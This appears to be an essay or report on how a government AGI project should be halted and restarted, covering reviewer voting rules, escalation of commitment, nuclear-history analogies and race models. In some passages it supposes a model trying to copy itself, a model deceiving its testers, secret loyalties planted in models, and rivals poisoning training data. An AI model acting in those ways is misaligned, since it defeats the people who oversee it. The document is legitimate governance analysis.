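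A president who decides alone, with the same skill as each of the three reviewers in the example, would stop 60% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. Some presidents would do much better and others much worse. Sah argues that societies which concentrate authority in a few people have more volatile results, because each person's ability or incompetence matters more. He adds that volatility is especially harmful when a loss past a certain point damages a society for a long time. That is a reason to divide authority over AGI, even if a single leader would do equally well on average.

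### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The figures in the table assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three trained in the same laboratory and relied on the same test, they would all miss a danger that the test missed. If they always agreed, the project would stop 60% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones under any of the rules. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, letting any one of them stop a run would catch about 77% of dangerous runs instead of 94%.

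Sharing a boss can also make every reviewer less willing to object. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without strong safeguards, the incentives inside a project will favour staff with less cautious views of the risk. If this pressure halved each reviewer's chance of objecting to a real danger, from 60% to 30%, at least one of the three would object about 66% of the time, barely more often than a single reviewer who could speak freely, at 60%.

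Adding reviewers may also make each of them less careful, even if they are all honest, because others will check the same run. Sah notes that someone whose approval is final has reason to be stricter than someone whose approval is only one of several.

Reviewers can be more independent if they work for different organisations, use different methods and have access to the original data. They should also record their judgements before they confer. Discussion can reveal evidence that one person has missed, but Sah warns that it can also spread one person's error to the rest. A written record would preserve the first judgements if the group later abandoned them.

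### When the most worried person decides

Giving more people the power to stop a project reduces the chance of missing a danger but makes false alarms more common. With 30 independent reviewers as skilled as the three in the example, at least one would object to about 96% of safe runs, so the project would hardly ever run if a single objection could stop it. If 5% of runs were dangerous and missing a danger were 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the best rule would require nine objections to stop a run.

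*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several people want to do what is best for everyone, but each judges the value of an action with some random error. If any one of them can act alone, the person with the highest estimate decides for all. In one of the paper's models, the chance that somebody takes a harmful action is already above 50% with only four people. The same problem arises when any one person can block something useful, because the most pessimistic person then decides.

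Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone discuss their evidence with the others, or allow for the fact that they would be acting against everyone else's judgement. A reviewer about to stop a run, for example, would ask how likely the danger is given that everyone else thinks the run is safe. This advice makes sense for a committee whose members have all studied the same report. It could be disastrous for an engineer who has just seen a model try to copy itself, since the others may be calm only because they have not seen it. The engineer also cannot wait for eight colleagues to object.

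A reply on an online forum, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who act without general consent often do good, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. In an AGI project, the argument for letting individuals act is much stronger for a short pause than for anything hard to reverse.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A project can use different rules for stopping and restarting. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technician pause a run but require a supermajority of the board to resume it. The stricter rule suits a restart because a mistaken restart might be irreversible, and because a paused project has time to consult more people.

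The rule also prevents the most optimistic person from deciding alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible. He kept this to himself until the war began, when fear of a German bomb led him to tell colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project and came to think that he had overestimated the German threat. An official who could restart an AGI project alone might do so because they had similarly overestimated a rival.

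The rules for American nuclear reactors already combine a mandatory stop with a difficult restart. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, an operator must shut down a reactor that exceeds a safety limit, find the cause and record how it will prevent a recurrence. It may not resume until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorises it. The NRC usually lets its staff approve the restart of a plant that shut down because of serious problems, though a plant that the commissioners ordered to close may need their approval to reopen (NRC, 2023).

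Restarts can also be too hard to approve. If nine reviewers with the same skill as before all had to approve a restart, they would block about 61% of safe ones. If six approvals were enough, they would block fewer than 1% of safe restarts and still stop about 90% of dangerous ones. These figures again assume that reviewers judge independently, but they suggest that a two-thirds rule with more reviewers can be much better than giving everyone a veto.

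Requiring unanimity is also a problem when the reviewers represent different governments or agencies. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) analyses a vote in which each party gains b if a proposal passes, but can get a smaller private benefit, s, by vetoing it. If each of N parties thinks that any other will refrain from a veto with probability q, approving is worthwhile only when b × q^(N−1) is at least s. If a veto is worth half as much as an agreement, each of two parties needs to be only 50% sure that the other won't veto. With nine parties, the number of founding countries in Forethought's proposed international project, each would need to be about 92% sure of every other. This calculation assumes that the parties decide independently, and they can reduce the problem by talking beforehand. Still, a rule that all nine must approve a restart could keep a project closed after most of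 them were satisfied that it was safe.

### What false alarms do to trust

Even a good rule for stopping can produce mostly false alarms. In the example where any one of three reviewers can stop a run, about 85% of the stopped runs would be safe. Staff might conclude that stops are usually a nuisance, and reviewers might start to keep their doubts to themselves. If each reviewer's chance of objecting to a real danger fell from 60% to 40%, the project would stop about 78% of dangerous runs instead of about 94%.

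A difficult restart could make people more reluctant to stop the work. An engineer who gets a strange test result may order a pause if they expect it to last an hour, but might hesitate if every pause led to a month of hearings and a board vote. Making it easy to stop the work therefore works only if the first check is quick and the harder restart procedure applies only to concerns that the check doesn't resolve.

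The reactor regulation makes a similar distinction. When safety equipment falls below the required standard, the operator must shut down the reactor or take a permitted remedy until the problem is fixed. The operator needs the commission's authorisation to restart only when the reactor has exceeded a safety limit. The automatic protection must also act early enough to correct a problem before the reactor reaches that limit.

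An AGI project could let a senior engineer end a pause within the hour if the cause was a broken sensor or a misread log. Signs of deception would go to the board, because no engineer could rule out deception that quickly. The project should also tell staff what each investigation found. A false alarm that exposes a weak test is useful, and staff who know this may be less tempted to ignore the next alarm.

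### Two keys and one president

The American military requires at least two people to be present when anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together. This two-person rule guards against accidents, breakdowns and treason.

The president, by contrast, can order a launch alone. Officers check that the order is genuine, but neither Congress nor the defence secretary has to agree. The main reason is speed. Missiles could arrive within about half an hour, and a president who had to find a second official might lose the chance to respond. The arrangement also leaves the decision to an elected civilian.

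The two-person rule makes a launch harder because either officer can prevent it by refusing to turn a key. In an AGI project, the equivalent dangerous acts are starting a large run, resuming one and giving a model more freedom, so these should need at least two people. If a project copied the rule directly and also required two people to agree to a pause, either of them could keep a dangerous run going by refusing.

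The president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is also a poor model for restarting a project. A launch decision may have to be made in minutes, but waiting a day for a second signature would use up only about half of 1% of a six-month lead. Speed is a much better reason to let the president stop a run alone. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the president this power partly because leaders may be the first to learn of some dangers, such as a diplomatic crisis with a rival that fears the project.

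Supporters of presidential control could reply that stopping is not always safe. If a model was defending the country's computer networks, turning it off during an attack might cause the harm that the halt was meant to prevent. The reactor regulation has an exception for a similar problem at plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, where operators who exceed a safety limit must take corrective action or shut down the affected part unless that would further reduce the margin of safety. An AGI project could follow this example by keeping a replacement ready for any model that does essential work. The objection is weak for a training run, because engineers can save the unfinished model and continue later.

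### Abuse of the power to halt

A foreign agent, an opponent of AGI or a jealous colleague could report a danger they know does not exist. If pauses longer than an hour need senior approval, even someone who forced a one-hour pause every day for six months would delay the project by only about seven and a half days, plus the time to restart each run.

Factions on the board could do more damage. If restarting required two-thirds of a five-member board, four members would have to agree, so any two could keep the project stopped. Those two might demand a bigger role for the agency they came from, or refuse to vote until the president changed an unrelated policy. Inside the project, a team whose run was waiting for chips might raise doubts about another team's model.

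The best protection against abuse is to make sure nobody gains by ordering a halt. Chips left idle by a pause could go to safety research rather than to the team that raised the alarm. Board members could be required to explain each refusal in writing and say what evidence would change their minds, which would make it harder to hold out for favours. The project should punish people who invent evidence but not those who make honest mistakes, or staff will stop reporting uncertain signs. Someone outside the project's management should decide whether evidence was invented, because otherwise a director who wanted to go ahead could accuse any worried engineer of sabotage.

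A foreign government might be able to stop a run without having an agent who has the power to halt it. If it knew that the project halted whenever tests could not rule out deception, it could corrupt the training data so that the model behaved strangely. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that rivals can restrain each other through sabotage only if a project's security is weak enough for them to see its progress and interfere. Better security would therefore make this and other kinds of sabotage harder.

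A project should not loosen its rule for stopping because a rival might corrupt its training data to force a halt. A model trained on corrupted data could be dangerous whatever the rival intended, and the project would need to stop to find out what had happened. Its leaders could limit what the rival gained by keeping the exact thresholds for stopping secret and restarting from a copy of the model saved before the tampering.

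## Whether leaders will stop when it costs them power

Rules about who may stop a project matter only if the people with that authority are willing to use it, and that depends on why they want to continue.

### Four reasons to continue

Some leaders have already committed money and reputation to the project. A president who has spent billions on AGI and promised to win the race would have to admit a mistake in order to stop.

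If a project halted, its director could lose a job and its agency could lose funding. William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's teams for controlling advanced AI. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he describes agreements that threatened departing employees with the loss of shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to undo these agreements after they became public. A government project could instead withdraw the security clearance that an engineer's career depended on.

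Belief in the mission can also keep people from stopping. When OpenAI was drafting its safety policy, Saunders was disturbed that the draft did not rule out releasing a model at the "Critical" risk level. He recalls a senior executive asking, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. People who trust only their own project with AGI can sincerely conclude that stopping would be reckless. Saunders thinks even those who have worked hard to make a system safe cannot be relied on to think critically about its dangers.

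The last motive is the power a finished system would give the people who control it. Replacing the leader may help with the first motive, because a successor has less reputation at stake, but it does nothing about this one, because the successor would gain the same power.

### Power over a finished system

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. In their summary for Forethought, they identify leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try, and warn that it could happen in established democracies. These leaders and officials would also decide whether a government AI project should stop.

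*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their work would remove this check. A head of state might have an AI workforce trained to obey no one else. Someone inside the project might give the models a secret loyalty that testers miss. Or a few officials might keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and weapons development to gain more and more control.

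The report analyses what AI might make possible, so it isn't evidence that any leader plans a coup. But a leader who would never break the law might still enjoy the influence such a system would bring and be reluctant to give it up.

The threshold for stopping, C / (C + L), shows how much this could matter. C is the cost of a needless halt and L the loss from ignoring a real danger. A leader who expects to gain power worth B would also lose B by halting a project that was in fact safe. That leader's threshold is

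p > (C + B) / (C + B + L)

If L is 99 times C and B is ten times C, the country's threshold is 1% and the leader's is 10%. At 5%, the country would be better off stopping, but the leader would want to continue. The gap would be smaller for a short pause, because it only delays the leader's gain.

A leader benefits from controlling an AI system only if the system obeys. A model that deceives its testers might also deceive the president, so good evidence of misalignment should worry even a selfish leader. Misuse is a harder case, because leaders who could use the system to dominate everyone else have little reason to see that as a danger.

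### Staw's experiment and its replications

Researchers have studied the first motive far more than the others. They call it escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course because one chose it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's financial executive. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while the other half read that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and divided a further $20 million between the two.

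On average, students gave the most money, $13.1 million, to a failing division that they had picked themselves. Those who had inherited the bad choice gave the division $9.4 million. When the chosen division had done well, students who had picked it gave it $9.2 million, and those who had not gave it $8.4 million.

Attempts to repeat Staw's finding have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, found no escalation in the condition where Staw had found it. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to Polish speakers and analysed 365 responses. It made no detectable difference whether participants had made the first choice themselves, and on average they gave more to a division that had done well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the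 big muddy*, an online record of replications, lists this study as a failed replication, along with a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings.

Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it in writing, but Białek and colleagues left this step out. Defending a choice may be part of what commits people to it. If so, a president who has defended an AGI project in speeches for two years is more like Staw's students than Białek's participants.

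The evidence is stronger for the effect of sunk costs, which are money already spent that can't be recovered. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 results. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. This means the average person who has already spent money is keener to continue than roughly two-thirds of people who have not. Results varied widely between studies. The effect was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment, and familiarity with economic decisions did not clearly reduce it.

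People who are responsible for a failure may also misjudge the evidence about it. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports experiments in which such people overrated information that favoured investing more, though they did not avoid unwelcome information. This overrating explained part of the extra money they invested. Giving the president the monitoring team's full report therefore does not guarantee that the president will judge it fairly.

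### Managers, bankers and heads of state

Most of the people in these experiments were students with nothing at stake. But *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) tested 123 employees of an engineering company who had managerial experience. In the scenario, the company had set aside $100,000 to win a customer and had spent $60,000 of it, but a competitor now seemed likely to make the sale. Participants could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything.

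Half the participants read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Some also read that the decision showed good judgement, and others read that it showed poor judgement.

| Who authorised the spending | Verdict on that decision | Chose to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| The participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) |
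| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, half of those who had authorised the spending chose to continue, compared with 45% of the newcomers, so bringing in a new person made little difference on average. The verdicts mattered more. Staw and a colleague had advised organisations to reassure managers that a failed decision had been reasonable, so that they would feel free to abandon it. In this experiment, however, reassured managers were the most likely to continue.

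Dunegan and colleagues conclude that it may be better to keep the original managers and confront them with the failure, but the experiment doesn't fully support this. The options were worded differently for the two verdicts, so the reassurance may not explain the whole difference. Blame in a made-up scenario also has no real consequences, whereas an official who expects real blame may hide the bad news.

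*Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), by Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, examined real decisions at 132 Californian banks over nine years. When a bank doubts that a borrower will repay, it can set money aside for the loss and eventually write off the loan, but doing so means admitting that the loan was a mistake. Banks did more of both after senior managers left. Changes on the board had no similar effect.

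This supports Staw's theory in a setting where real money and careers were at stake. But new managers also have a selfish reason to write off old loans, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors and make their own later results look better. A new president could likewise blame the last one for a dangerous AGI project, but unlike a bad loan, the project might still be very valuable to the new president.

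Heads of state may be less prone to escalation than students and bankers because they have advisers to challenge them, or more prone because opponents will exploit any retreat. In July 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned President Johnson that once the United States had suffered heavy casualties in Vietnam, it could not stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation. Johnson announced 50,000 more troops that month, and American forces stayed until 1973. One war that ended badly cannot show how often presidents behave this way. The experiments make it likely that past commitments influence presidents too, but they cannot show how strongly. They also did not test the last motive, because none of them offered anyone power over other people.

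### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

The United States began building the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the United States continued the project and tested its first bomb on 16 July.

Few people could have stopped the Manhattan Project. President Roosevelt had that power until he died on 12 April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, received his first full briefing on 25 April from Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Congress could hardly cut off the money, because most of its members knew nothing about the project.

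The men around the president had reasons to finish the atomic bomb. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that failure would bring relentless investigation and criticism. The physicist Leo Szilard, who met Byrnes that May, later recalled him asking how Congress could be persuaded to fund atomic research if it saw no results from the money already spent. Byrnes also hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Groves later wrote that Truman's decision was essentially not to interfere, because the plans were already in motion.

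Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, at the end of 1944, after hearing that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. His departure did not slow the American project. By his account, security officers had a file falsely accusing him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell colleagues his real reason for leaving. He later said that many of them stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work.

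In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued against using the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. It proposed showing the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island, and warned of an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson, and it is unclear whether Stimson read it. The advisory panel of four physicists told the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

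In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the terms in detail. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves kept it for about a week before passing it to Stimson's office on 1 August. Truman never saw it. According to Saunders, Groves also looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

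Neither document asked the government to stop building the bomb. By then, even the project's critics assumed the work would be finished. Saunders concludes that anyone in a race should write down in advance the conditions for leaving it. If the Manhattan Project had set a rule in 1942 that it must stop once the German threat ended unless the president renewed it, Roosevelt would have had to decide in late 1944 whether to continue, a choice that nobody was actually asked to make. He might well have renewed the project because of Japan or the Soviet Union.

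Truman did order one halt, on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. He forbade any further atomic attack without his express permission, although another bomb was nearly ready. Once a president turned his attention to the bombing, he could stop it in a day.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear weapon does its damage directly after one person decides to launch it, while she expects the harm from AI to come later, when people misuse models that companies have released. She accepts that the analogy is a useful warning against leaving enormous responsibility to single individuals.

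Her point about released models applies less to a secret government project, but the Manhattan Project is an imperfect guide to such a project for other reasons. Its scientists argued about the use of a weapon that worked as intended, whereas an AGI project might have to halt because nobody was sure the system was under control. Leaders might give up a system that could turn on them, even if they would never give up a working weapon. Germany's surrender also made it clear that the original reason for the race was gone, and an AI race may never have such a clear sign.

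### The Army hands over the atomic programme

After the war, the Army lost control of the programme. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers serve on a new atomic energy commission and set heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. The public now knew about the bomb, so scientists from the project could campaign openly against the bill. Truman withdrew his support. In 1946 Congress passed a different law that put five civilians in charge, and the Army handed over its laboratories, factories and weapons on 1 January 1947.

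Several things made this easier. The bomb had worked and the war was over, so nobody had to admit failure. Most of the scientists and plant workers kept their jobs. The law gave the armed forces a liaison committee that could challenge the commission's decisions, and Groves became head of a new military organisation for atomic weapons. He had wanted the armed forces to keep custody of the bombs, but he did not have the authority to decide that.

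Truman himself gave up very little, since he appointed the commissioners and still controlled the use of the bomb. The programme also grew under its civilian leaders, producing many more weapons. The transfer shows that a powerful agency can lose control of its project if the president and Congress both want it to, but not that a president would give up control or that anyone would stop the work.

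### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa ended its nuclear weapons program entirely. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. In February 1990 he ordered the weapons dismantled, and workers finished the following year. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993, and international inspectors checked that they were gone.

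De Klerk had known about the programme as a minister, but he had not started it and said he had never been enthusiastic about it. The bombs had also lost most of their purpose, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government no longer feared a Soviet-backed invasion. Giving them up would help end the country's isolation. The white minority government was also about to negotiate its own replacement, and some observers suspect that the prospect of losing power gave it another reason to disarm, because it did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

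Truman and de Klerk both inherited a nuclear weapons project. Truman continued his and de Klerk ended his, so a new leader is not enough to end a project. The main difference seems to be what each man thought the weapons were still worth. A government AI project would probably resemble Truman's, because a system is most valuable when it seems close to overtaking every rival. A president who inherited one in the middle of a race would have a good excuse to stop but would be strongly tempted to continue.

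### Ways to make stopping cheaper

Governments could make a project's authority lapse unless somebody renews it, so that stopping becomes the default for the whole project, as checkpoints make it for a single training run. Such rules have a poor record when the person who renews the authority also benefits from it. By law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, but presidents have kept extending Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than 45 years. The Nunn-McCurdy law also makes termination the default, but defence secretaries have usually saved their programmes. Renewal would be a better test if it needed the consent of Congress or an expert board.

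No experiment seems to have tested this kind of rule on leaders of a large project, but one finding suggests a possible drawback. *When action-inaction framing leads to higher escalation of commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) reports four experiments in which people who received bad news about an investment wanted to act, and were more likely to continue when the instructions presented continuing as the action and stopping as doing nothing. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations. A renewal vote could also encourage leaders to continue, because voting yes would feel like a response to the crisis. A vote between renewing the project and starting a prepared pivot might avoid this, since both options would be actions.

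There is more evidence for having a different person decide on a restart, though the evidence conflicts. Staw's original experiment and the study of banks support this, while the Polish replication and the experiment with managers suggest it may do little. It takes almost no resources, so a project should probably do it anyway. The person should come from outside the project and not gain control of the system if work resumes. Otherwise the rule would only address the wish to protect a reputation, and the person could still gain power by approving a restart.

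A government could also judge leaders by how they decide rather than by how things turn out. In laboratory experiments, students who expected to explain how they made their decisions put less into failing investments than those who expected to answer for the results. Judging leaders this way should help a president who fears that a halt will look foolish if the danger turns out not to be real. But the experiment with managers suggests that reviewers should not just praise the original decision. They should ask whether today's evidence justifies continuing, and give credit to a leader who stops for good reasons even if later tests show that the model was safe. No study has shown that voters would give leaders the same credit.

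The last of these designs promises staff and leaders a role after a pivot. Saunders thinks it unrealistic for an AI company to send everyone home, and suggests that it could move people from building more capable models to making existing ones more reliable. A government project could do this too, or employ its engineers to verify that other countries were keeping to an agreement. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a promise makes a halt more likely.

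History gives some indirect evidence. The 1947 transfer went fairly smoothly for staff who kept their jobs. South Africa laid off many of its weapons workers, and some reportedly threatened to reveal secrets unless they received better severance pay. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western countries paid thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber's survey of Russian scientists, published in 2005, found that those with Western grants were less willing to consider working for countries such as North Korea. Other work can therefore help stop dangerous skills from spreading after a programme ends, but these payments played no part in the decision to end one.

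A guaranteed job may satisfy an engineer, but no job could match the power a leader might gain from superintelligence. It may be more effective to ensure that finishing the project would not give a leader that power. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the most advanced systems shared among several groups. They propose these safeguards to prevent coups, but the safeguards would also leave a leader with less to lose from a halt. They have not been tested on AI as powerful as the report describes. A leader who hoped for exclusive control would have good reason to oppose them, so Congress would need to write them into the law that creates the project, before anyone knows who will be in charge when it nears completion.

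## Whether a rival's progress rules out a halt

Even a leader with nothing to gain personally from finishing the project might refuse to stop because a rival would carry on. If the rival is less careful, a halt might only give it the lead without removing the danger. Clayton made a version of this argument in September, when he rejected a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made another in November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

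The usual reply is that a system nobody can control is dangerous no matter who builds it. Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that the United States should prevent authoritarian states from dominating the world with AI, but doubts that racing would achieve this if the winner could not control its system.

### What a country gains by stopping alone

Both sides have a point, and a hypothetical example shows where they disagree. Suppose the next training run has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and pausing to fix a fault would cut this to 5%. If a less careful rival overtakes the project during the pause, the rival's system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If the rival's system works instead, that outcome is half as bad as a disaster.

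If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's success as a loss of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.20 from going ahead, 0.05 from pausing and keeping the lead, and 0.65 (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) from pausing and losing the lead. Pausing is therefore better if the chance of being overtaken is below 25%. This threshold falls to 16% for someone who thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and rises to 60% for someone who would not mind it at all.

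If the rival is certain to overtake the project and would take at least as much risk, pausing alone is never better than continuing in this calculation, even if AI is dangerous whoever builds it. That danger is a much better argument for an agreement than for a unilateral pause, because it gives both governments the same reason to stop.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains mathematically why competitors cut safety even when none of them wants a disaster. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

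A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the hostility between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

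s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this gives a number above 1, the teams take full precautions. With five teams, full hostility and μ = 2, each team settles at a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Everyone would be better off if they all took more care, but a team that did so alone would be more likely to lose.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

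| Teams | Hostility (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

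Knowing more can also make a disaster more likely. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the hostility between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. At full hostility, a team ahead by 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.3, while a team ahead by 1 could take full precautions. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But when hostility is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

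The model gives a qualified reason to merge a country's AI companies into one government project. If capabilities are public and hostility is 0.5, going from five teams to two would reduce the chance of disaster from 45% to 23%. But if the merger alarmed other countries and raised hostility to 1, the chance would fall only to 42%.

These percentages show how the incentives work and are not forecasts. Each team in the model makes one choice about safety and cannot pause to fix a fault or negotiate. In the model, the harmful information is about capability, but evidence that both sides' AI systems share a dangerous fault might make both more careful. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need, and that coordination could let teams escape the race to the bottom.

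### Three, six or twelve months to fix a fault

A government project can use some of its lead to pause, which the teams in the model cannot do. In the invented case, the rival is six months behind. Suppose the project stops training while its engineers fix the fault, and its leaders want to finish at least one month ahead. The remaining lead depends on how fast the rival advances during the pause.

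| Time needed for the fix | Rival keeps its pace | Rival slows to half its pace | Rival speeds up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead | 1.5 months ahead |
| Six months | Level | 3 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| Twelve months | 6 months behind | Level | 12 months behind |

If the leader paused, a rival might slow down if it had been copying the leader's methods or training on the answers of the leader's models. It might speed up if it saw a chance to win and bought more chips. If the rival stole the leader's model, it could eliminate the lead overnight, whether or not the leader paused.

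The project can pause alone for three months in all three cases, but for six months only if the rival slows down. If the rival keeps its pace, the rival would also have to pause for at least one of the six months. A twelve-month fix would require the rival to pause for at least seven months.

Leaders could stop before reaching that agreement. They could pause alone for five months while they negotiated, as long as the rival began a matching pause by the end of the fifth month. That schedule is tight because declaring chips under MIRI's draft treaty could take about four of those months. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's geopolitics division prepare a detailed plan for what to do if an unacceptable risk is discovered, along with plans in case a model is stolen or a rival reaches AGI.

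The estimate of the rival's position could also be wrong. If the real lead was only three months, even a three-month fix would need a short matching pause by the rival. And engineers would rarely know at the start how long a fix would take. It therefore makes sense to open talks with the rival early, even if the fault looks small, although this may reveal that the project is in trouble.

A rival that trained its models in a similar way might meet the same fault months later. The project could show the rival how to detect the fault, which might slow the rival down without a treaty if its leaders took the evidence seriously. If they ignored it, the project might have to either pause and lose its lead or continue a run it did not trust.

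### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the American lead over China differ partly because they measure different things. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

If the rival keeps its pace and the project holds one month of its lead in reserve, the project needs a four-month lead to pause alone for three months, a seven-month lead to pause for six, and a thirteen-month lead to pause for twelve. Epoch's smallest gap would be just long enough for the three-month fix, and its average gap just long enough for the six-month fix. The twelve-month fix would require a gap near the largest.

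Ratings by users suggest a smaller difference. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, cites Stanford University's AI Index for scores on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. At that difference, people would prefer the American model's answer about 55% of the time. The article's description of this as a 2.7% gap means little because the scale has no natural zero. People's preferences in conversation are also a poor guide to which model is better at hacking or AI research.

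The hardware gap may be much larger. The Straits Times reported in November that Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, because his government restricts chip sales to China and wants to show that the restrictions work. A country with worse chips can train a competitive model by using more of them or better algorithms, but it may find it harder to keep up as training runs grow. The chip gap is therefore most useful for judging how fast a rival could move during a long pause.

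Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief may matter as much as the actual gap, because a country that thinks it can win has less reason to accept a pause.

None of these figures directly measures the lead of a government project. Comparisons of public models leave out systems that companies or states keep secret. An American project that combined several companies' chips might be further ahead than any single company, but a secret Chinese project might be closer behind than China's public models are. A president told that the rival was "six months behind" should ask what had been measured and how wide the range was.

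### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

President Truman had to decide how to respond to a rival's progress when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb used on Hiroshima.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. When the committee met at the end of October, it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed a crash programme. A ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad. He had written that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

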